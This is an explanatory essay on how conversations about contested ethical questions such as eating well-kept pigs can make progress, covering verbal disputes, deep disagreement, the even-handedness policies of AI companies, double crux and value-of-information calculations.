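# Making progress in long conversations about contested ethical questions

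## What a moral disagreement consists of, and what would count as progress

A contested ethical question is one on which informed people still disagree after discussing it at length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and meat-eating as the usual examples. People now take such questions to AI assistants, and Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that users increasingly rely on large language models for moral advice. A long conversation of this kind can fall into a loop, in which new turns only restate considerations already raised. Whether an assistant can do better depends on what would count as progress, which depends on what people in a moral disagreement disagree about.

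### A conversation that goes round

In an invented example, a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat from animals that a farmer has raised well and killed painlessly. The assistant answers that some people think animals have an interest in staying alive, while others see nothing wrong with a painless death after a good life. The user narrows the question by adding that the pigs on this farm live outdoors and that none of them would exist if nobody bought pork. The assistant replies that many people find this important, though others would say that the pigs still have an interest in staying alive. The user then asks what a pig loses by dying now, since it makes no plans for next year. The assistant calls this a thoughtful question, says that some people see no harm in a painless death while others believe that animals deserve to live, and concludes that it all depends on one's values.

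Two of the six turns, both the assistant's, add nothing. Its opening reply offered two considerations. The user then added two more, that the pigs owe their existence to the people who eat them and that a pig has no plans that death would frustrate. The assistant acknowledged the point about existence without evaluating it, then returned to the pig's interest in staying alive. Its last reply repeated what it had said at the start. The remark about values doesn't name any value, and the user could have made it before asking, though it sounds like a conclusion.

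The philosopher Jeff McMahan responds to both of the user's points in *Eating animals the nice way* (2008). He argues that no individual has an interest in being brought into existence, and that having given an animal its life does not entitle anyone to take it back, since the same reasoning would let parents kill their children. He grants that an animal's lack of plans makes its death a smaller loss, but denies that it makes the loss nothing. People put their pets through painful treatment to save their lives, which would be hard to defend if an animal's future did not count. The user might reject either answer, but hearing them would have given the user specific arguments to consider.

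When the assistant starts repeating itself, the cause is probably not a lack of relevant considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared frontier models' rubrics for analysing moral cases with rubrics written by people, and found that the models' rubrics included 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones. Writing a rubric is different from holding a conversation, so this result is not conclusive, but it suggests examining how a model uses the considerations it identifies. Kierans and colleagues likewise distinguish mentioning a consideration from working it into the reasoning.

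### Four things to disagree about

The dispute over the pigs has at least four parts: facts, words, principles and weights.

The facts in dispute include what pigs feel and whether they can look forward to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* cites evidence from behaviour, brains and evolutionary origins that cattle, chickens and pigs are sentient. It also reports that free-range animals typically go to the same slaughterhouses as factory-farmed ones, and that both the journey and the slaughter can hurt. A user who learns this may decide that the question, which includes the word "painlessly", describes few real farms. Many moral disputes stem from factual disagreements like these. For example, people may differ over the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects.

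People can also seem to disagree about ethics when they are only using a word differently. If one person says that a painless death does a pig no harm and another says that it does, they may disagree only about what "harm" means.

Even if they sort this out, they may still disagree on principle, over whether painless killing wrongs an animal and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several rival grounds for thinking it does: killing violates a right to life, deprives the animal of a life worth living, treats it as a mere tool, or interferes with its natural capacities. Someone who objects to the deprivation should care how many good years the pig had left, while someone who believes in a right to life need not. On the other side, some philosophers hold that killing a creature is wrong only if it has long-term goals or could form them. Others appeal to replacement. *The Replaceability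 Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* sets out the reasoning: if a farmer kills a contented animal painlessly and raises another contented animal in its place, the new life offsets the good that the killing prevented. Critics answer that nobody would accept this as a defence of raising people for their organs, so its defenders must explain why it works for pigs.

Two people can share a principle and still reach different verdicts because they weigh things differently. McMahan's argument about eating meat is an example. He denies that animals have the rights that persons have, so he compares interests. If an animal would supply one meal each for twenty people, he counts on the human side only the difference in pleasure between eating meat and eating plants, over the few minutes each diner spends tasting the meat. On the animal's side he counts several years of good life, discounted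 heavily because an animal's mind has only weak connections to its own future. He concludes that the animal's interest easily outweighs the diners'. A reader who discounts more steeply, or who thinks that a shared meal is worth more than its taste, could accept the method and reach the opposite conclusion.

McMahan also describes a case that helps to separate these parts, in which animals live well and nobody kills them, but their genes make them die in good health at the age when their meat tastes best. A person who objected only to the killing should have no complaint, so a person who still objects has learned that they also object to something else. McMahan finds it hard to say what would be wrong with the scheme, but he is uneasy because a parallel scheme with human beings seems plainly impermissible.

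### Taking the word away

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a test for the part of a disagreement that concerns words, which he calls the method of elimination. In a verbal dispute, the parties disagree because they use a word differently, and the disagreement disappears once they replace the word. To test for this, they stop using the word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that captures part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they now have a clearer version of it. If they find none, it was probably verbal. Asking for definitions instead is unreliable, because people often cannot say what they mean by the words they use.

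The quickest way to handle "harm" is a variant that Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, which splits a word into numbered versions. Let harm-1 mean making an animal suffer, and let harm-2 mean leaving it worse off than it would otherwise have been. Both parties can agree that a painless death does not harm-1 the pig. They can probably also agree that it does harm-2 the pig, if the pig had good months ahead. But they may well disagree again about whether it is wrong to harm-2 a pig for the sake of a meal. Their original dispute was therefore partly about the word "harm" and partly about whether an animal's lost future counts against killing it.

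The test can mislead in ethics. If the parties go on to ban "wrong", then "ought", then every other moral term, they might agree on every sentence they can still form about the pig, the farmer and the meal. Chalmers thinks their dispute would still be substantive, and that they would only have run out of words to state it. He calls terms like "ought" bedrock, meaning that they are so basic that nobody can restate a substantive dispute about them in simpler terms, and he thinks few terms qualify. An assistant can therefore usefully ban "harm" or "natural", but it misuses the method if it bans "wrong" and announces that nothing remains to argue about.

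### Where argument may give out

Once the words are clear, can argument settle the rest? *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 1985) starts with two people discussing the order of their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can persuade each other with reasons because they share much that neither mentions, such as knowing the local roads and preferring their ice cream frozen. Fogelin calls an exchange normal when it rests on broadly shared beliefs and preferences and on shared procedures for resolving doubts. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about last year's triples can look in the record book.

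A deep disagreement, in Fogelin's sense, arises from a clash between the propositions that frame an argument. It persists after both sides have answered the ordinary criticisms, such as bias or vagueness, and facts do not settle it. People can agree on when a fetus has a heartbeat and still differ about its moral status. They can also agree on the whole history of racial discrimination and still differ about affirmative action quotas, because one side assumes that only individuals have moral claims and the other assumes that groups have them too. Fogelin thinks that stating these assumptions openly does not help much, because each belongs to a system of beliefs and ways of acting that support one another. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such a dispute, but adds that deep disagreements need not be common.

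Other philosophers have tried to soften Fogelin's conclusion. Larry Wright distinguishes Fogelin's modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from the more radical claim that they cannot be resolved rationally at all. Henderson (2020) discusses Richard Feldman's reply that the rational outcome may be for both parties to suspend judgment. One can also doubt Fogelin's premise, since arguers may need to share fewer beliefs about the topic than he supposes, so long as they share certain skills and a commitment to procedure, such as answering the objection the other person actually made.

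The dispute about the pigs may be a deep one, since it is at least partly about moral standing, or who or what can have a claim, as Fogelin's examples are. Yet McMahan makes fair progress by appealing to things that most meat-eaters already accept, such as that a vet may hurt a dog to save its life. Nobody knows how often moral disputes reach a point where the two sides have no shared premises left to argue from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in ideal circumstances, and says it is premature to estimate with confidence how many there are, partly because philosophers have not settled which influences on moral belief count as distortions. So an assistant can seldom tell at the start which sort of dispute it is dealing with. It can find out by arguing, or helping the user argue, until the shared premises run out. The assistant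 in the example may have been right that everything depended on values, but it said so in its third reply, before anyone had checked.

### Five results worth having

If some moral disputes will not end in agreement, progress has to include other results. At least five seem to qualify, and a conversation could reach any of them without the rest.

1. The parties remove a verbal dispute. They stop arguing over whether a painless death is a "harm" and ask whether the lost months matter.
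2. They locate a crux, a sub-question such that a person who changed their answer to it would change, or greatly weaken, their main conclusion. For this user it may be whether a creature without plans loses anything by dying. (If both parties share the crux and answer it differently, it is a double crux.)
3. A person's own views become more consistent. A user who excuses the killing of pigs because they have no plans, but would be appalled at the painless killing of a healthy dog, has to find a difference or give something up.
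4. A person comes to understand the other side in terms that it would accept. Someone who thought that vegetarians cared only about suffering can now state the argument from lost life well enough for a vegetarian to sign it.
5. A person changes their view for reasons that they endorse, and can say what those reasons are.

Chalmers counts a clarified disagreement as progress, as well as an agreement. In *Dialogue*, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad and a partner took a similar approach to their disagreement about whether language models have grasped what it is to be good. They hoped to finish with a list of more precise disagreements. On abortion, Davidad gave great moral weight to a fetus once it is viable, because it could then survive independently. The partner objected that most babies would not survive without their parents either, and doubted that incubation technology would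 change much. Davidad thought it would, so they had narrowed their disagreement about abortion without resolving it.

Understanding the other side is useful even to someone who never changes their mind. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws this point from John Stuart Mill, who held that engaging with even a wholly mistaken view helps a person understand their own view better.

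The five results above do not include agreement itself. Suppose a person moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking with an AI. As Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out, this person may have reconsidered, or may have grown tired, yielded to social influence or deferred to something that sounded authoritative, and the score would be the same in each case. Agreement can also be merely verbal. Two people may both say that farmers should treat animals humanely when one means a quick death and the other means no slaughter. People who must decide something together still need some agreement, if only a meta-consensus, which is agreement on which considerations matter and how they bear on the options. But in a conversation between one person and an assistant, agreement seems worth having mainly when it comes from results like those five.

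Researchers can't score a moral conversation by whether it ended at the right answer, because even a philosopher who believes that there is a truth about eating pigs has no agreed place to look it up. Kierans and colleagues separate two standards that researchers might use. They can test whether a model predicts the judgments that a given population would make, but that amounts to an opinion poll, and populations can be wrong. Or they can test whether a model validly derives a judgment from the principles of a given moral theory. This does examine the reasoning, but a utilitarian and a Kantian might each produce a valid derivation and reach opposite verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, hold that reasonable moral pluralism precludes a definitive ground truth, and they would assess models for reasonableness and consistency instead. Acceptable answers are also weaker evidence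 than they appear. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises a warning from Haas and colleagues that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning while lacking stable commitments. An observer can still judge the course of the conversation by whether each reply dealt with the point just made, and whether the user can say more exactly at the end than at the beginning what they think and why.

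## The case for even-handed answers

The assistant in the conversation about the pigs mentioned two sides and never gave its own opinion. It seemed to be following a policy of setting out the main views fairly when informed people disagree about a moral question, and leaving the verdict to the user. It did this badly, but there are good arguments for the policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, have both adopted versions of it.

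### Why withhold a verdict

One argument applies to AI in particular, because a single system talks to so many people. People who ask their friends about eating meat get different answers, so one friend's mistake affects few people. A popular assistant gives roughly the same answer to everyone, so its mistakes affect many more. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic introduces the exercise for requests that might be dangerous, but it fits opinions too. Experiments have found that chatbots can change people's moral views, so a slight push on a moral question, repeated in every conversation, could shift what a whole society thinks.

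Users may seldom miss a verdict when an assistant withholds one. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. This is weak evidence, since people may ask for moral verdicts more often than for voting advice. Withholding verdicts may also protect users from the assistant's influence less than one might hope, because an assistant that endorses nobody still chooses which facts and arguments to present in all the other conversations.

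Even-handed answers also respect the user's own judgment. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on an AI as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided their trust depends on how reliable it is. That condition is hard to meet for moral verdicts. A patient can often find out whether a treatment worked, but a user whose assistant approves of eating well-kept pigs will not find out later whether it was right. The user can at least examine an argument. OpenAI takes a similar position in its current Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI wants its model to raise considerations the user may have overlooked, without treating its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

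Defenders can also appeal to reasonable pluralism, the idea that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still reach different moral views. If so, a confident verdict on eating meat would overstate what anyone knows. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, comparable to unresolved problems in mathematics. But on its own, this argument supports modesty more than silence. Mathematicians say how they expect open problems to turn out, and an assistant could likewise give a tentative opinion. The case for saying nothing also needs the point about scale, since even a tentative opinion could move many people if they all heard the same one.

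Finally, withholding opinions may earn trust. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair, and compares it to professionals who deal with the public and generally keep their politics to themselves. Suppose an assistant tells a farmer that free-range pigs usually go to the same slaughterhouses as other pigs. The farmer might believe this from an assistant that hadn't taken a side, but dismiss it from one that had just argued for vegetarianism. If so, an assistant is more useful as a source of facts when it withholds its own opinion on the ethical question.

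### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on political and social topics, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. It should still report facts accurately and fully, even on sensitive topics. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn this balance off, for example in an app for practising debates.

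Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a model should be balanced by default but argue for almost any position when a user asks. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, it should defend taxes, and OpenAI marks "I'm not here to convince you!" as a wrong answer. The model should not avoid a topic merely because it is controversial, since OpenAI regards refusal as itself an agenda that favours the status quo. It also should not change its stance just to agree with the user. When a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, OpenAI's sample answer is to flip an imaginary coin.

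OpenAI does not want the model to give a balanced answer when a question has no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. The model should say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It should do the same, without a lecture on complexity, when asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. Even on settled matters, OpenAI does not want the model to issue blanket condemnations or try to persuade the user.

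On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz judged it philosophically and practically similar to the old version. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in hard cases. The older examples about tall people and nuclear war have the same weakness. They don't help with the question of whether a farmer may keep a pregnant sow in a crate too small to turn round in, which many people would consider settled, though some farmers would disagree.

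The two companies also differ on when an assistant should present both sides. Anthropic's wording makes this depend on whether a consensus exists, which is a fact about people, while OpenAI's makes it depend on whether an opposing view is valid, which is a judgment about arguments. In 1800, for example, there was no consensus against slavery, so an assistant that followed the consensus test would have set out both sides. One that followed the validity test might have condemned slavery, but only if its makers had already seen that the arguments for it were bad.

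### How to test for even-handedness

To test a model for even-handedness, a laboratory needs a measurable definition. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that accuracy isn't enough, because a system can mislead people using only true facts, and that "objectivity" is too unclear to help. He proposes a standard he calls maximum equal approval, under which as many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

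Suppose 100 meat-eaters and 100 vegetarians read an answer about the pigs. If 90 of the meat-eaters and 60 of the vegetarians find it fair, the answer fails, even though most readers on both sides find it fair. An answer that satisfies 70 of each does better. One that satisfies only 40 of each satisfies both sides equally but is still poor, because a better answer was available. The people whose views are at stake judge the answer, so the laboratory doesn't have to decide what is fair. But someone still has to define the sides. Many people who eat meat object to factory farming, and vegetarians disagree about whether the killing or the suffering is the main problem.

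Anthropic says it measures political bias in Claude as part of its election safeguards. OpenAI has published an evaluation of how well its models comply with the Model Spec as a whole, in which the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. In earlier generations, models that reason at length before answering complied clearly more than those that do not, but this gap had closed among the later models. The overall score also covers honesty and handling high-risk situations, among other things, so a model could score well and still favour one side of moral disputes.

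Stray's test would probably also miss the problem in the conversation about the pigs, which was that the assistant's third reply repeated its first. Each reply mentioned both sides politely, and a panel of meat-eaters and vegetarians might have approved of all three. Raters would notice the repetition only if they read the whole conversation and asked whether it had made progress.

### Whose views go into the balance

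An assistant cannot present every view, so somebody has to choose which ones to include. A Lawfare critique of Anthropic's constitution argues that the company has already chosen a Western liberal ethics centred on the self-determining individual. Anthropic admits that its approach is not fully neutral between ethical positions, and aims for value judgments that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with. A person who thinks mainly in terms of duties to family or to God might find even a carefully balanced answer oddly framed, because it weighs one person's autonomy against another's.

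Some evidence suggests that models lean this way. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person, for example, could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but had two children to think of. Because models train on Reddit and might remember the threads, the researchers had a model rewrite each post and kept only the rewrites that no longer resembled posts from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human judgments each, or 51,776 in total. The researchers then put each dilemma to ten language models, as many times as there were human judgments of it, and compared how often people and models found the behaviour acceptable.

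The models matched people well where people agreed with one another, and less well as agreement fell. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. If people split 50–50, a gap of that size means the model gave the same verdict about 84% of the time. Pooling the answers of several different models reduced the gap only slightly, to about 30 points.

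Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned and only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People appealed to inclusivity, communication and child welfare more often than the models did.

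These results come from models of the GPT-4o-mini and o1 generation, which newer ones have since replaced, and from commenters on one forum, who don't represent humanity. The comparison is also between a crowd and single systems, and anyone asked the same question 32 times would sound narrower than 32 strangers. But that is also the situation in the argument from scale, where one adviser takes the place of many. Defenders of even-handedness can therefore cite part of the finding, because if a model tends to settle on one verdict where people are divided, that is a reason not to have it give verdicts.

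The narrow range of values is a harder problem for defenders of even-handed answers, because an assistant that withholds its verdict must still decide which considerations to mention. The earlier finding that models' rubrics cover most of the considerations in human ones is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that models can list many considerations when asked to, even if they rely on only a few to justify a verdict. Russo and colleagues also tried a remedy. They counted how often people appealed to each value on a given topic, drew sets of values at random in those proportions and prompted the model to reason from them. This improved the match with human judgments by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. But the method copies the priorities of the forum's commenters, so it also misses whatever they overlook.

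### Does even-handedness cause the loop?

If the assistant tries to balance every reply, it looks for a counterpoint each time the user makes a new point, and before long it runs out of new ones and reuses the old ones. This seems to have happened in the conversation about the pigs.

An assistant can be fair without balancing every reply. It could spend a whole turn on the user's point that pigs don't make plans, provided it would examine a vegetarian's argument just as closely. It could ask whether by "harm" the user means suffering or the loss of a future. It could mention that the journey to the slaughterhouse is often painful, which bears on whether the death is painless. And it could ask whether a painless death takes anything from a healthy dog, which makes no plans for next year either. None of this tells the user whether to eat pork. A reader's comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*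 suggests that a model should separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of merely presenting both sides.

The companies' policies seem to allow this. OpenAI wants its assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" willing to challenge a user's thinking, and Anthropic wants Claude to help people reflect in ways they would endorse. By those standards, the imaginary coin is a poor answer for a user who sincerely wants help deciding. The assistant could decline to choose and still say what the choice seems to depend on.

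Critics can answer that questions push people too. The question about the dog challenges someone who eats pork. An assistant that asked it, but never asked a vegetarian whether it would be better if these contented pigs had never lived, would be taking a side without admitting it. Defenders can reply with Anthropic's thought experiment, which is to imagine 1,000 people raising the subject, some from each side, and check that the assistant would question all of them equally hard. A question also leaves the user more room than a verdict does, since the user can answer it or explain why dogs are different.

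Withholding a verdict is harder when the assistant has to say whether an argument works. Suppose the user claims that a farmer may kill the pigs because they owe their lives to farming. An honest assistant should say that this argument fails, for the reason McMahan gives, though its conclusion might still be true for other reasons. But after twenty turns in which most of one side's arguments have failed, the user can guess what the assistant thinks. Defenders of even-handedness can accept this, since the user has seen every step and can dispute any of them, but they must object if the assistant treats a bad argument as equal to a good one to stay neutral. Those who want assistants to argue back would also have the assistant state the view that its assessments imply.

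## The case for looking for the crux

An assistant that withholds its verdict can still help a user find out what the verdict depends on. Some people think this should be the main task of a conversation. They think conversations loop because people keep arguing about points that could not change anyone's mind, so someone should ask early which points could. The best-known method for this is double crux. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, published an explanation of it in 2016.

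### How double crux works

CFAR uses the example of two people who disagree about whether students should wear uniforms. They look for a second disagreement that matters to both of their conclusions, such as whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The supporter says they would stop supporting uniforms if this were false, and the opponent says they would accept uniforms if it were true. They still disagree about uniforms, but they agree on what the answer depends on, so they know what evidence to look for. CFAR counts this as progress even before anyone finds the evidence. The forum LessWrong has a simpler example, in which two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because only one of them thinks it contains crocodiles.

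The procedure has five steps.

1. The parties find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a test case. Instead of asking whether Steve should be more sociable, they ask whether Steve should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday. Questions about what to do are usually easier than questions about what is better.
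3. They look for cruxes. Each person first lists their own, so that neither copies the other, and then they compare lists.
4. They check the crux. Each person imagines learning that they were wrong about it, and notices whether their conclusion would really change.
5. They repeat the process. B is often still too vague to settle, so they look for a C that B depends on, and so on, until they reach something that they can research or test.

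The argument for looking for the crux is that people know their own beliefs better than their opponents do. In an ordinary argument, each side guesses what the other's view rests on and attacks that, while hiding the weak points in its own. One person may then spend ten minutes proving something the other never cared about. Letting the other person say at the start that the point wouldn't change their mind saves time.

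### Two cruxes about the pork

Suppose the user who asked about the well-kept pigs has a sister who thinks it is wrong to eat them, and the two ask an assistant for help. The assistant first asks each how sure they are. The user is about 80% sure that eating this pork is fine, and the sister is about 80% sure that it isn't. The assistant then suggests a concrete question: "The farm sells half a pig at a time. Should your family buy one this autumn?"

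Next it asks them both to write down what would change their minds, without looking at each other's answers. The user lists three beliefs that might matter: the pigs don't suffer, they would not exist if nobody bought pork, and a pig loses nothing important by dying because it has no plans. The sister writes that the pigs suffer on their last day, that killing them takes away months they would have enjoyed, and that pig farms pollute rivers.

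The assistant tests each item. "If the argument about existence turned out to be a bad one," it asks the user, "would you stop buying the pork?" The user would not, so that argument is not a crux and they don't need to spend three turns on it. The sister says she would object even to a farm that didn't pollute, so she crosses pollution off the list.

This leaves the factual question of whether the pigs suffer on their last day. It is a crux for the user, who would not buy meat from a frightened animal, but not for the sister, who would object to the killing anyway. The assistant can say: "Only one of you would change your mind over this, but it is easy to check. Could you ring the farm and ask where the pigs are killed?" If the farmer replies that a slaughterman comes to the farm and stuns each pig in its own pen, neither sibling will change their conclusion, but they can stop arguing about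 the journey to the slaughterhouse.

The other question, whether a creature without plans loses anything that matters when it dies painlessly, is about values. The user would refuse the pork if persuaded that it does, and the sister would eat it if persuaded that it doesn't, so this is a double crux. The assistant might say, "You now agree about how these pigs die, but you disagree about whether the months they would have had count for anything." Then it asks each of them to imagine being wrong. If the user says, "I'd probably still buy it, but I'd feel bad," the answer would change the user's moral judgement more than what they buy, and the assistant should reword the question to match.

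The assistant then brings up the painless killing of a healthy stray dog that nobody would miss. If the user doesn't object even to that, the siblings' deeper crux may be whether an animal's death matters in itself or only to those who would miss the animal, which they can't settle by calling the farm.

In most conversations the other party to the disagreement, like the sister, is not there. CFAR distinguishes a strong version of the method, in which both parties have agreed to use it, from a weak version, in which one person tries to improve the conversation alone. An assistant talking to one user is usually limited to the weak version. If it withholds its own view, it has no cruxes to offer, but it can still find the user's. CFAR thinks it is fine to concentrate on one side when only that side has clear cruxes. It also warns that asking for someone's underlying reasons can sound like a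 trap to a person who already feels attacked, so an assistant may do better to ask what the user sees that others miss.

### The double crux bot

The Double Crux Bot already tries to play the assistant's part in this example. Its developers built it on a GPT model during a residency in 2023 because they thought double crux was easier with a facilitator and few people had access to one. Two people who disagree can start a session with it in Slack or Discord. It helps them spell out their reasoning and looks for a belief that, if changed, would make each of them reverse their position or greatly change their confidence in it. It does not negotiate or propose a solution.

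The developers describe two colleagues who disagree about whether their organisation needs a code of conduct. One thinks a badly enforced code would do harm, and the other thinks even an unenforced code would improve the culture, so the double crux may be whether such codes need enforcement. Both colleagues want a good place to work. The developers recommend the bot for people like this, who are building something together, and think it is less useful when people don't share a goal. This seriously limits its use in ethics. The siblings could have used the bot to discover that they needed to ring the farm, but their disagreement about the value of a pig's life is closer to the kind it works badly for. The developers released it in beta to find out from users whether it helped at all.

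### Do opinions have cruxes?

Lewis (2017), the best-known critic of the method, doubts that there is usually a crux to find. *Contra double crux* argues that when reasonable people disagree about a difficult topic, each of them usually relies on many considerations. For example, an atheist who came to think that the existence of evil is no argument against God would probably remain an atheist for other reasons, and a believer who came to think it is a good argument might likewise keep their faith.

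Suppose someone who is undecided about a view finds five independent considerations in its favour, each of which doubles the odds that it is true. The odds are now 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. If one consideration turns out to be mistaken, the odds fall to 16 to 1, or about 94%, and the person hardly changes their mind. But if a single consideration had raised the odds from even to 32 to 1, losing it would leave the person undecided again. The person has a crux only in the second case. Double cruxes should be rarer still, since both people must have the same crux.

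Lewis adds that one person's crux is often not the other's, as with the pigs' last day, which was decisive for the user but not for the sister. People can also agree that a consideration counts but disagree about how much. He thinks good philosophers already have a better method. They each offer the considerations that move them most, rank them by how much difference a discussion could make, and work down the list, moving on when a topic stops being productive. A utilitarian and a Kantian know that their moral theories are often a double crux for a question like euthanasia. But they know that neither will abandon a theory in an afternoon, so they discuss something that one of them might change their mind about.

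Instructors who have taught double crux agree that people often fail to find one, but say that single cruxes are useful too. They also think cruxes are more common than they look, because a person's many considerations may share a hidden assumption. Someone may have a dozen reasons to think a dropped stone will accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of them are irrelevant if the person is on the Moon. A vegetarian's many arguments about pigs may all assume that an animal's interests count. The advice in the 2016 text is also less strict than the word "crux" suggests. If a person's view rests on eight considerations, any five of which would be enough, CFAR advises them to say so and carry on.

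On contested moral questions, it seems safer for an assistant to ask which two or three considerations matter most to the user, and how much their view would shift without each, than to insist on a single crux. If the assistant insists on one, the user may invent it to be helpful, and the rest of the conversation will then be about a point that doesn't matter much to them.

The evidence that double crux works is also thin, and mostly testimony. Its teachers have reported several hundred successes, but these come from people who chose to attend a workshop and often paid a lot for it. Satisfied customers also vouch for medical treatments that fail in proper trials. In one informal comparison, the teachers taught double crux to half of a workshop and general principles of good discussion to the other half. The double crux group did better at resolving disagreements, but only that group had also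 learned to make disagreements concrete, which may explain the result. Lewis suspects that most of the benefit comes from qualities the method presupposes, such as humility and good faith. If he is right, people who already have these qualities would do just as well without looking for cruxes.

A further objection applies especially to ethics. CFAR lists confidence in objective truth among the prerequisites for double crux, and holds that almost any well-defined question has an answer, even whether orange is superior to green. It also advises people to talk about what they could observe "rather than how things feel or what's good or bad". That is good advice for an argument about school uniforms and bullying, but the siblings' second crux is about what is good or bad. If an assistant pushed them towards something observable, such as the level of stress hormones in a pig's blood, it would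 replace the sister's concern with one that is easier to measure.

Defenders can reply that a search that ends in a value has not failed. The siblings began with six considerations between them and finished with one that explains most of their disagreement. People can also examine a value without measuring anything, as the case of the stray dog shows. But this defense claims less than CFAR does for factual disputes, where the parties learn what to investigate by finding the crux. People who find a value crux may have nothing to investigate, and they still need a way to argue about it.

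### How much a question is worth

If most considerations matter a little and a few matter a lot, it would help to put a number on each. Value of information does this. It is the expected fall in a person's uncertainty about a main question from learning the answer to a sub-question. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty by entropy. If a person thinks that something has probability p, their uncertainty in bits is

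H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the person is certain either way. Let q be the probability that the answer to the sub-question is yes. Let p1 be the person's probability for the main question if the answer is yes, and p0 their probability if it is no. Then

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p1) − (1−q)·H(p0).

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of this. A person thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. They also think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening first. If it happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 is 25.

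The person starts with H(25%) = 0.81 bits of uncertainty. They would have 0.34 bits left after a yes and 0.88 after a no, for a weighted average of 0.77. The question is therefore worth about 0.04 bits, or 5% of the initial uncertainty. All of that value comes from the one-in-five chance of a yes. A no would leave the person slightly more uncertain than before, because it would move them closer to 50%.

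An assistant could use the same calculation to decide what to ask about the pork. Suppose the user is 80% sure that buying it is fine and thinks there is a 20% chance that the pigs suffer on their last day. Learning that they do would lower the user's confidence to 20%, and learning that they don't would raise it to 95%. That question is worth about 0.35 bits. Now suppose the user thinks the argument about existence is equally likely to be good or bad, but learning which would only move their confidence to 78% or 82%. That question is worth about 0.002 bits, nearly 200 times less. In practice, an assistant would have to guess most of these figures or ask for them, and few users would like being asked. But even with rough guesses, the assistant would have avoided the argument about existence.

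### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The figures on AI risk come from one of the most thorough attempts to find the crux of a disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the forecasting tournament that preceded it, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records at prediction) discussed threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

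In April and May 2023 the researchers tried again with a smaller group and more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, as does the team's 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. They debated on a forum and in moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views and then propose cruxes, mostly questions about whether an event would happen by 2030. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the best 33.

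The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion may not have caused much of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

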